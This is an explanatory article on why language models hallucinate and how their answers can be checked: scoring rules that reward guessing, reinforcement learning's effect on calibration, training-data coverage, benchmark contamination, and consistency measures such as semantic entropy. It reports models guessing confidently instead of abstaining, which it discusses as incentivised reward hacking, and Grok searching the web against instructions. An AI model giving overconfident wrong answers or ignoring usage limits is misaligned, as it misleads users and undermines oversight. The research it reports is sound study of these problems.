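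When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. At a penalty of zero, where the instructions were always to guess, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Even without the safeguard, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. So a user can make a model more cautious by describing the penalty for a mistake. But the models were still not cautious enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero without the safeguard.

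These experiments show that accuracy scores discourage abstention, but not how much hallucination the scores have caused. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper names two contributing factors, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive not to abstain, but doesn't separate them empirically. The 2026 paper's design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both, but the honest response to each is different, which provides a way to isolate the incentive.

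Benchmarks put pressure on developers, but developers choose their own training rewards and don't have to copy a leaderboard's scoring. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older model.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

In pretraining, a model gets the best score by matching its probabilities to the frequencies in the text. Take the model from the first section that puts 0.6 on 1912 and 0.4 on 1913, and suppose that, on questions like this, the first option is right 60% of the time. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct continuation. If $q$ is the probability on 1912, the average penalty is

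$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$. The model's probability is then an honest one.

Reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training, has the model produce answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. If only a right answer earns a point and the model says 1912 with probability $q$, the average reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, or $0.4 + 0.2q$. This is highest at $q = 1$, so the best policy is always to say 1912. The model then assigns a token probability close to 100% to an answer that is right 60% of the time.

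OpenAI reported a change in this direction for GPT-4 in 2023. Kalai and Vempala reprint its charts, which show that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but matched less closely after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is an older model, and the charts cover multiple-choice answers rather than free text. Still, the result explains why a wrapper should not treat a finished assistant's token probabilities as probabilities of being right, even if the provider reveals them. Reinforcement learning can also make repeated answers agree more than the model's knowledge justifies.

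Post-training can also teach a model to abstain. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes part of the mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a "can't answer" response is on by default. When a question concerns a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the default, and the model answers. With the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the default stayed on and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

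Anthropic suggests that some natural hallucinations arise in the same way, when the model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person. On this account, the riskiest questions are about people just well known enough to switch off the default. The evidence comes from one model, and the method requires access to internal states that API users don't have.

### Can a model avoid hallucinating?

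*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues disagree. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala had likewise warned readers not to infer from their title that hallucination is inevitable.

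The birthday example shows how such a program can avoid errors without violating the bound. Suppose a model answers correctly for everyone in its training data and says "I don't know" about everyone else, so its error rate is zero. All of its output lies above the threshold, but 20% of the training text consists of true dates for people it has never seen, which lie below the threshold. So $\delta$ is 0.20, and the bound is 0.20 − 0.20, or zero. The model is miscalibrated as an imitator of text, because the people who wrote the text gave dates where the model says "I don't know."

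That kind of miscalibration does not harm a reader. Confidence scores can still be calibrated in the sense that matters for a wrapper. A wrapper that withholds answers can avoid the bound in the same way, without changing the model inside it.

Avoiding the bound is easy in theory because the imaginary model can identify exactly which people were absent from its training data. A real system has to estimate this, and it will also withhold some right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates this tradeoff with 25,000 simulated answers, 25% of them wrong. The confidence scores are almost perfectly calibrated, but the scores of right and wrong answers overlap. With these distributions, a confidence threshold strict enough to cut wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5% would also cut right answers from 75% to about 35%.

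The disagreement over whether hallucination is inevitable depends largely on whether the system has to answer every question. If it does, it will get some wrong, because some facts, such as some people's birthdays, are not recorded anywhere. A system that can decline to answer can avoid errors entirely, though perhaps only by being of little use.

### How often the 2026 models answer wrongly

Developers have handled this trade-off quite differently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall in fields including law, health and software engineering. Its net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and ignores abstentions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, including abstentions and partial answers. OpenAI's post uses the term for the share of all questions answered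 wrongly, which gives a much lower figure for the same model.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, as of the start of November 2026, gives enough figures to reconstruct the full results of two leading models. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions below, and some other entries, are calculated from the published figures, so they are approximate.

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
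|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, but when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than two-thirds of the time instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right but makes less than a quarter as many errors. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, which suits a user who wants at least 75% confidence, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude about 2, compared with 0 for declining every question.

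GPT-5.5, in its "xhigh" setting, was a more extreme case on an earlier version of the benchmark in spring 2026. Artificial Analysis gave it the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a net score of only 20. Those scores imply that it answered about 37% of the questions wrong and abstained or gave partial answers on only about 6%. They are not directly comparable with those in the table, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

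A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering most questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score, so it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On a copy of the leaderboard from about September, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. OpenAI explains in its post how that can happen. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little ability has to assess whether it has enough to answer.

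## What does hidden training data prevent a user from judging?

Users who had a copy of the training text could do more than count singleton facts. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which team won Finland's women's basketball league in 2023. With the training text, they could look for reports of that season and check whether those reports named the right team or contradicted each other. They could also check whether the developer stopped collecting text before the final. If they were using the question to test the chatbot, they could search for the question itself to see whether the chatbot had been trained on it.

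Each of these affects how far to trust the answer. If the data has no reports of the season, the model can only guess. If the reports agree on the wrong team, the model may repeat the error every time, as with the story about Einstein and school mathematics. If the reports conflict, its answers tend to vary. The model has no information about a final played after the cutoff, the date when data collection stopped, unless the system searches the web. If the data included the test question and its answer, a correct reply is weak evidence of how the model will handle the next question.

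### Rare topics and wrong answers

Some developers publish their training data, so researchers can compare what a model was trained on with which questions it answers correctly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its correct answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

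Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who could read the relevant background text did best on them. Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the number of relevant documents in the training data affects accuracy. They trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped substantially on questions that lost many documents, and both versions did badly on questions that had few to begin with.

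These models are now old, and none of them searched the web. When the researchers put a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer into the prompt, the models no longer did worse on rare facts. How well the training data covers a topic should therefore matter less when a chatbot finds a good source than when it answers from memory.

Poor coverage of a subject in the training data lowers accuracy but does not necessarily increase hallucination, because a model can decline to answer. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B were both less accurate on obscure subjects than on popular ones. Llama's hallucination rate was higher on the obscure subjects, while GPT-4's was lower.

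The most detailed recent evidence comes from tests of OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all of their training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked the models multiple-choice questions about subjects in the data and about events after 25 March 2025, which the data could not contain. They repeated each question and measured consistency as the share of replies that chose the most common option. The results below are for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

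| Subject of the question | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent in the training data | 92% | 97% |
| Named once in the training data | 68% | 82% |
| Events after the cutoff | 44% | about 79% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the model had learned something about many of the subjects it saw only once. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, a score of 68% would mean it knew the answers to about 58% of those questions.

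Consistency falls much less than accuracy as subjects become rarer in the training data. The gap between them is 5 percentage points for frequent subjects, 14 for those named once and 35 for events that don't appear in the data. If answers on two topics agree equally often, a user should therefore trust them less on the topic the training data didn't cover, but the user doesn't know which topic that is.

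The 44% is probably too low for post-cutoff questions in general, because Ye and colleagues removed every question that any of three OLMo 2 models had answered correctly even once in free text. They did this to make sure the models had no prior knowledge of the events. They report that the gap between seen and unseen subjects persists without this filter, though its size varies. The news questions may also differ in difficulty from the others.

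### From averages to single answers

Topic coverage predicts a model's average accuracy much better than it predicts whether a single answer is correct, which is what a user needs to judge. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that contain both its subject and its object. The correlation between log frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.93.

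They then tried a simple rule for individual facts, predicting that the model would be right whenever the frequency exceeded a threshold. With the best threshold for each language, the rule's accuracy ranged from 60% in Spanish to 84% in Greek. In English it was 82%, but the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so always predicting a correct answer would have been almost as accurate.

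Both counts also require knowing the correct answer. To count documents that mention both Dante and Florence, someone must already know that Dante was born in Florence. A user could substitute the model's own answer, but then a popular falsehood would get a high count too.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, took short word sequences from the question and the generated answer, which are all a detector would have, and searched for them in the 1.3 trillion tokens of training data behind the RedPajama models. The frequency of a question's wording in that data predicted hallucination on open-domain questions only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The model's token probabilities were more informative. Adding the counts to them raised the accuracy of a small decision tree from 77.3% to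 78.1% on one benchmark and from 58.8% to 72.7% on another. At least part of the larger gain came from the counts helping the tree spot malformed replies that consisted only of "Q:".

Exact wording is a poor measure of coverage. In one of the benchmarks, 44% of five-token sequences from the questions did not appear anywhere in the training data, although the facts behind them might have. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, measured similarity of meaning instead. They turned each text into a vector, so that texts with related meanings lie close together, and estimated how densely the training texts surround a question $q$:

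$$\text{density}(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x_i, q).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the vectors of the training texts, and the kernel $K_h$ is large for texts near the question and close to zero for distant ones. The bandwidth $h$ sets how close a text must be to count as near.

*LMD3* tested its measure, the density of training texts near a question, by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on data that included copies or paraphrases of 1,000 benchmark questions. Density reliably predicted accuracy. The result was weaker for ordinary pretraining data, where the paper measured how well Pythia 6.9B predicted text rather than how often it answered correctly. Density had no clear relationship with how well the model predicted the wording of the benchmark questions, and only a slight one with how well it predicted the correct responses. *LMD3* is therefore good evidence that near-copies of a question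 in the training data improve the answers to it, but not that a density score could flag errors in everyday use.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lets users compare an OLMo model's reply with its open training data. It highlights the longest passages in the reply that appear word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. This takes about 4.5 seconds because the data is indexed in advance in sorted order, much like a dictionary. If a reply says that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the matching documents and often follow a link to the original web page.

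Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match is neither the cause of a reply nor evidence for it. The matching page might be wrong, or the model might have learned the fact from a paraphrase that the tool doesn't find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a related weakness in code. Renaming the variables broke up the matching passages, and the true source no longer ranked first for longer snippets. So even with fully open data, a user has to judge whether the sources are right and cannot be sure what the model retained from them.

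### Calibration questions that the model has already seen

Hidden training data also affects the wrapper. An engineer fits the wrapper's scores to a calibration set, often taken from a public benchmark. The model's developers may have trained it on the same questions, which researchers call contamination.

If a share $c$ of the calibration questions was in the training data, the measured accuracy is

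$$a_{\text{measured}} = c\,a_{\text{seen}} + (1-c)\,a_{\text{new}},$$

which exceeds the accuracy on new questions by $c\,(a_{\text{seen}} - a_{\text{new}})$.

Suppose a wrapper asks a model each question five times, and on 100 calibration questions all five answers agree. The model gets 80 of these questions right, so the engineer sets the wrapper to report 80% whenever five answers agree. But 40 of the questions were in the training data, which the engineer can't see. The model got 38 of those right, and 42 of the other 60. When five answers agree on a question outside the training data, they are right only 70% of the time.

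If a wrong answer costs four times as much as a human check, the wrapper will accept all these answers, although checking every one would be cheaper. Contamination may also do the most harm where the scores are highest. In Ye and colleagues' results, the model was more consistent on subjects it had seen, so leaked questions will tend to be among the answers a wrapper relies on most.

*LUMOS* also reports results on school mathematics that give a sense of the size of the effect. OLMo 2 32B solved 90% of the training problems from the benchmark GSM8K, which were in its data, and 88% of the test problems. It solved 82% of GSM1K, a set written later to resemble GSM8K. Differences in difficulty may explain some of the 8-point drop from the training problems. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caution against dismissing benchmark results just because contamination is possible. They judged that for models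 with 7 billion parameters, the effect of leaked questions was probably too small to invalidate the scores. Today's leading models are far larger, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on them.

Writing new questions or taking them from private records, such as a company's past support requests, is safer than rewording a public benchmark, provided that the model's developer doesn't train on what its customers send. Rewording is unreliable because training on paraphrases alone raised accuracy in the *LMD3* experiments.

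Questions about events after the cutoff cannot have leaked into the training data either, but they can bias the wrapper in the opposite direction. A model without web search has no access to the answers, so a wrapper fitted to those questions would underestimate the reliability of the model's answers about older events. New questions about old facts work better for such a model, and post-cutoff questions suit a system that searches the web. In either case, the calibration questions must resemble the ones users will ask. Statisticians formalize this condition as exchangeability.

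### What developers disclose

Commercial developers usually announce a cutoff date but little else about their data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on what they publish about their models. The 2025 edition found that transparency was declining, and information about training data has become harder to obtain across the industry.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's 2025 template, developers list the main types of data, the large datasets, and the web domains that supplied the most text. The summary can help a copyright holder find out whether a developer copied a large site.

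A summary of the largest training sources would do little for the person asking about Finnish basketball. The league's own site is probably too small to be included. Wikipedia would almost certainly be included, but its name doesn't show whether the text about the 2023 season was correct, whether a filter removed it, or how much of it the model was trained on. The summary could also easily miss benchmark questions, because they take up so little space.

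An outsider could instead count mentions in a public corpus and assume that the hidden one is similar. Kandpal and colleagues found some support for this when they ranked questions by the number of relevant documents in five corpora collected by different teams. The rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. They also used one of these corpora to estimate counts for GPT-3, whose data is secret, and saw the same general pattern, though they warn that the estimates may be inaccurate. The method can suggest which topics are obscure, but it can't account for text that a developer licensed, generated or deleted.

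### Eight sports leagues and 640 questions

Jadair, an engineer who has worked on human spaceflight, looked for a check that needs no disclosure. In an earlier post, he had proposed judging a language model the way aerospace engineers judge a simulation, which they trust only near conditions they have tested. His framework multiplies three factors: how densely the training data covers the topic, how close the data comes to the specific question, and how stable the answer is. A question about the wire gauge for a 20-amp circuit might get 0.95 on each factor, which gives a score of 86%. A diagnosis of Lyme disease from a list of symptoms might get 0.95, 0.25 and 0.50, which gives 12%.

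Jadair made up these numbers for illustration and acknowledged that the factors are related, so multiplying them can count the same weakness more than once. The larger obstacle is that a user can observe only one of the factors, stability. His follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, looks for substitutes for the other two.

He chose eight sports leagues, from America's National Football League (NFL) to the Finnish women's basketball league, and tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast. In his main question, he asked for the total playing time, in hours, of the season ending in 2023, including playoffs but not overtime. The models could search the web, but he expected no page to state the total, so they would have to calculate it from the number of games and the length of each. He calculated the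 correct answers by hand.

He asked each model the question five times per league, in separate conversations with memory switched off, and then repeated the whole exercise. That makes 320 answers in 64 groups of five. He scored them with

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{answer} - \text{truth}|}{\text{truth}}, \qquad \text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}},$$

averaging accuracy over each group.

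He used the other 320 questions to probe what the training data covered. With web search off, he asked for the winning score in each league's final game for each of five seasons, which is easy to look up. He reasoned that a refusal would suggest that the training data lacked the topic.

He also asked the models how confident they were in their answers about playing time. Averaged over each group, stated confidence had an R² of 0.02 with accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that is explained by a straight-line fit to another. In one reply about the Finnish league, Gemini stated 90% confidence in a figure that was almost 30% off. The R² between stability and accuracy was 0.94, and it rose to 0.995 across the 52 groups that remained after Jadair removed those in which the model had refused the easy question.

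He had first tried using the number of Google results for each league to measure coverage. Gemini's accuracy dropped for leagues with fewer than about 50 million results, but he abandoned the count because the easy questions seemed more informative. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, counting the documents that mention just one of them no longer predicted accuracy. A search count for a league's name is the same kind of count, so it probably won't predict accuracy on the rarest facts either.

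The easy questions seem to measure something about coverage. The three leagues with the fewest search results accounted for 80% of the refusals about seasons before the models' cutoffs. The models gave no answers about the Finnish league in five of its eight runs, and every answer they gave in the other three was wrong.

But whether a model refuses also depends on how willing it is to guess. Gemini answered for every league and every season before its cutoff, including leagues it consistently got wrong, so the filter removed none of its results. For dates after the cutoff, Gemini answered 69% of the time, compared with 31% for Grok, 13% for Opus and 0% for ChatGPT. Apart from one lucky guess by Gemini and a few questions on which Grok searched the web against instructions, those answers were wrong. For these questions, knowing the cutoff date would have given a user a better warning than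 whether Gemini answered.

### How much of the correlation is arithmetic?

An R² of 0.995 is extraordinarily high for anything involving language models, and part of it follows from the way Jadair defined his two measures. Suppose four answers in a group of five are exactly right and the fifth is wrong by a share $d$ of the true value. Mean accuracy falls by $d/5$. The sample standard deviation is $d/\sqrt{5}$, or about $0.45d$ as a share of the true value, so stability falls by roughly that amount. For moderate errors,

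$$1 - \text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1 - \text{stability}}{\sqrt{5}}.$$

Every group with a single error lies close to this line, whatever the model or topic. A program that gave four true answers and one with a random error of up to 30% would get an R² of about 0.99 without any training data.

Many of Jadair's groups probably resemble this case, because 93% of the 320 answers were more than 90% accurate, and his most extreme results certainly do. For the NFL, ChatGPT and Grok each gave the length of the games, including stoppages, instead of the playing time in one answer out of five. Those two groups scored far below all the others but stayed in the filtered data, where such outliers have a large influence on R².

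The relationship breaks down when several answers share the same error. In this hypothetical example, each wrong answer is 30% too low.

| Wrong answers out of five | Mean accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 94% | 86% |
| 2 | 88% | 81% |
| 3 | 82% | 80% |
| 4 | 76% | 82% |
| 5 | 70% | 100% |

After the third wrong answer, stability rises while accuracy keeps falling. Similarly, in the experiment, the five groups furthest from the trend all came from the Finnish league and the Swedish Hockey League, and four of them were more consistent than accurate. In some, the model did not recall or look up the number of games and kept guessing too high, which Jadair calls a dangerous failure.

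The experiment adds two findings to the arithmetic. Most errors were isolated rather than shared, and refusals on the easy questions identified most of the exceptions. The results from Ye and colleagues make the second finding more plausible, since consistency overstated accuracy most on events that OLMo 2 had never seen. But the filter improved R² only from 0.94 to 0.995, and 0.94 is the fairer comparison with the 0.02 for stated confidence, because both use all 64 groups.

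Jadair developed the procedure on half the data and tested it on the rest. The trend from the first half predicted average accuracy in the second with a mean error of 0.3% and a maximum of 3.6%. The second half included a new model, Grok, but used the same leagues and questions. Most answers were close to perfect, so even predicting the same accuracy every time would have been nearly right most of the time.

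The measures work for only some numerical questions. If a model answers 1912 three times and 1913 twice when the true year is 1912, its accuracy and stability are both above 99.9%, although two answers in five are wrong. Jadair recognises that his measures don't work for text and suggests semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers. He describes the work as exploratory, meant to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them. For a user, the easy question is most informative when the model refuses it or gets it wrong. A correct answer shows that the model has learned one fact about the topic, but the harder question may depend on others.

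## What does agreement among repeated answers show?

Jadair could measure stability with simple arithmetic because his models answered in numbers. Most answers are sentences, so a wrapper has to compare their meanings. It sends the same question several times in separate conversations, works out which answers agree, and scores how much they disagree.

The procedure assumes that a model's answers will be consistent when it knows the fact and vary when it is guessing. In the ideal case, a model with no information about someone's birthday gives all 365 dates equal probability, and ten answers will all be different about 88% of the time. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a model can also repeat a popular falsehood, such as the story that Einstein failed mathematics at school.

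### The consistency hypothesis

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three statements about the similarity between answers to the same question:

- **Sim-Any:** a correct answer is more similar to the other answers, right or wrong, than an incorrect answer is.
- **Sim-Correct:** a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is.
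- **Sim-Separate:** correct answers are more similar to one another than incorrect answers are to one another.

Suppose six of ten answers share one meaning, three share another, and the last has a third. Let the similarity of two answers be 1 if they share a meaning and 0 if they don't. Each cell below gives the average similarity for correct answers, then for incorrect ones.

| | Sim-Any | Sim-Correct | Sim-Separate |
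|---|---|---|---|
| The six are correct | 0.56 and 0.17 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.50 |
| The three are correct | 0.22 and 0.48 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.71 |

When most answers have the same wrong meaning, only Sim-Any fails. It is also the only statement a wrapper can use, since applying Sim-Correct or Sim-Separate requires knowing which answers are correct.

Xiao and colleagues tested the statements on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translating questions into SQL, a database language. They collected 30 answers per question, five at each of six temperatures. On every dataset, all three statements held on average, and Sim-Correct showed the largest difference.

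The averages hide a lot of variation between questions. Xiao and colleagues also split each dataset into groups of questions and ran a t-test on each group. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the difference for Sim-Any was statistically significant in 60% of groups of about five questions. That figure may be too high, because an ordinary t-test treats the pairs of answers as independent, but each answer appears in 29 pairs.

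For questions answered in words, the experiment mostly measured both similarity and correctness by shared words, which could by itself create part of the relationship between them. The relationship still held in the SQL results, which avoid this problem because an answer counted as correct if running it returned the same data as the reference query.

The relationship was weaker for a model fine-tuned on database queries than for one given only a few examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make wrong answers less varied. They compared two different models, so something other than fine-tuning may explain the gap.

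### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the idea to whole passages. Their method takes the passage the user received, generates $N$ more passages from the same prompt, and checks each sentence of the original against every new passage. In the version that worked best, a language model answers whether new passage $n$ supports sentence $i$. The check $x_i^n$ is 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for any other reply, and the sentence's score is the average:

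$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n.$$

If 15 of 20 new passages don't support a sentence, it scores 0.75, which marks it as a likely hallucination.

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labeled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were accurate. They report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is not comparable with AUROC. On this measure, a random detector's score equals the share of sentences that it is meant to detect, so chance level for detecting inaccurate sentences is 73%.

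| How the method compares a sentence with the new passages | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the closest sentence in each passage (BERTScore) | 82.0% | 44.2% |
| Multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answered from each passage | 84.3% | 48.1% |
| How rare its rarest word is across the passages | 85.6% | 58.5% |
| A classifier's probability that each passage contradicts it | 92.5% | 66.1% |
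| Asking a language model whether each passage supports it | 93.4% | 67.1% |
| Random detector | 73.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-3's own token probabilities reached at most 87.5% and 54.0%, so using text alone worked better here than using those probabilities. A harder test excluded entirely invented passages and looked for completely invented sentences in the rest. The best version scored 53.2%, compared with 29.7% for chance. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the new passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score rose to 65.3%. Repeated answers were therefore a useful substitute for a source, though less effective than a real one.

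### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. It has three steps:

1. Sample $M$ answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The second step relies on entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" alone isn't a claim, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

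The algorithm takes the answers in order and compares each one with a single member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. On 300 answers they checked by hand, its judgement of whether the meanings matched was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage.

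The original version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group, so it needs more than black-box access. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), who defined confabulations as wrong and arbitrary answers, proposed a discrete version that only counts answers. If group $C_i$ contains $n_i$ of the $M$ answers, then

$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{n_i}{M}.$$

For the ten answers split six, three and one, the calculation is

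$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, $\ln 10$ or about 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they are all right or all wrong.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the original version on OPT, an open 30-billion-parameter model, where it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the groups alone gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten answers fell into 1.9 groups on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

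Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test with six open models and five sets of questions, again with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' hidden states. The discrete version performed about as well as the original. The test counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors the method cannot detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations.

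These results are now dated. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tried the discrete version on a newer model, GPT-5.4, and got AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven small datasets, little better than chance on most of them. They grouped answers differently from Farquhar and colleagues, which may explain part of the drop.

### Answers as points in a network

Entailment gives a yes or no, but similarity in meaning is often a matter of degree. In the example of Zeus's patron city, "Olympia" and "Greece" only partly agree. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the answers as points in a network and give each pair a similarity $w_{jk}$ between 0 and 1.

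They tried several measures of similarity. The simplest is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of different words in both. It is easy to compute but misses negation, so "It is safe" and "It is not safe" score 0.75. A classifier's probability that one answer entails the other worked best. The probability that two answers don't contradict each other was less useful. For example, when asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, the model gave answers that included "There's no cure" and "a large flock of birds". These don't contradict each other, so the contradiction-based score indicated confidence, although most of the answers were poor. The entailment-based score indicated high uncertainty.

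The degree of an answer is the sum of its similarities to all $m$ answers, including itself. Dividing by $m$ gives that answer a confidence score, and the average of $1 - w_{jk}$ over all pairs gives the uncertainty for the whole question:

$$C_{\text{Deg}}(j) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_{jk}, \qquad U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}.$$

In the ten-answer example, each of the six has a confidence of 0.6, each of the three has 0.3, and the remaining answer has 0.1. The uncertainty is 0.54. Semantic entropy gives only one score for the whole question.

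Another measure estimates the number of meanings. It uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the network divides into clusters:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_k \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k).$$

Here $W$ contains the similarities, $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the degrees, $I$ is the identity matrix and the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $L$. If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the answers form separate groups, $U_{\text{EigV}}$ equals the number of groups, which is 3 in the example. With partial similarities, it can lie between whole numbers. For two answers with similarity $a$, it equals $2/(1+a)$, which is 2 when they are unrelated, 1 when they are identical and about 1.33 when the similarity is 0.5.

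A fourth measure, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the answers and gives low confidence to any answer far from the centre. The raw values can exceed 1, so an engineer has to calibrate them before a user can read them as probabilities.

On TriviaQA with LLaMA 13B, keeping only the half of the questions with the lowest degree-based uncertainty raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of network measure. Xiao and colleagues later scored each answer by its average word overlap with the others, which is essentially its degree, and reported AUROCs of 0.82 on CoQA and 0.80 on TriviaQA. Using the harmonic mean instead, which falls sharply if any similarity is low, raised the CoQA figure to 0.85 but made no difference on TriviaQA.

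### Temperature and the number of answers

All these measures stop working at temperature 0, but raising the temperature makes the answers less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference.

More recent results suggest that the best temperature depends on the questions. Pawar and colleagues tested a classifier that combines the spread of meanings across answers with token probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 increased its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.71 on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.46 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. Users of Claude Opus 5 cannot adjust the temperature, because it accepts only the default.

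Another approach is to deliberately make the model produce different answers. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) reports that this gave better uncertainty estimates than existing methods on several question-answering tasks.

A few answers provide most of the benefit. Lin and colleagues found that three answers were enough to greatly improve accuracy when the wrapper rejected uncertain answers. In the SelfCheckGPT experiment, checking against 4 new passages instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, ten answers gave the highest average AUROC, though the best number varied between datasets.

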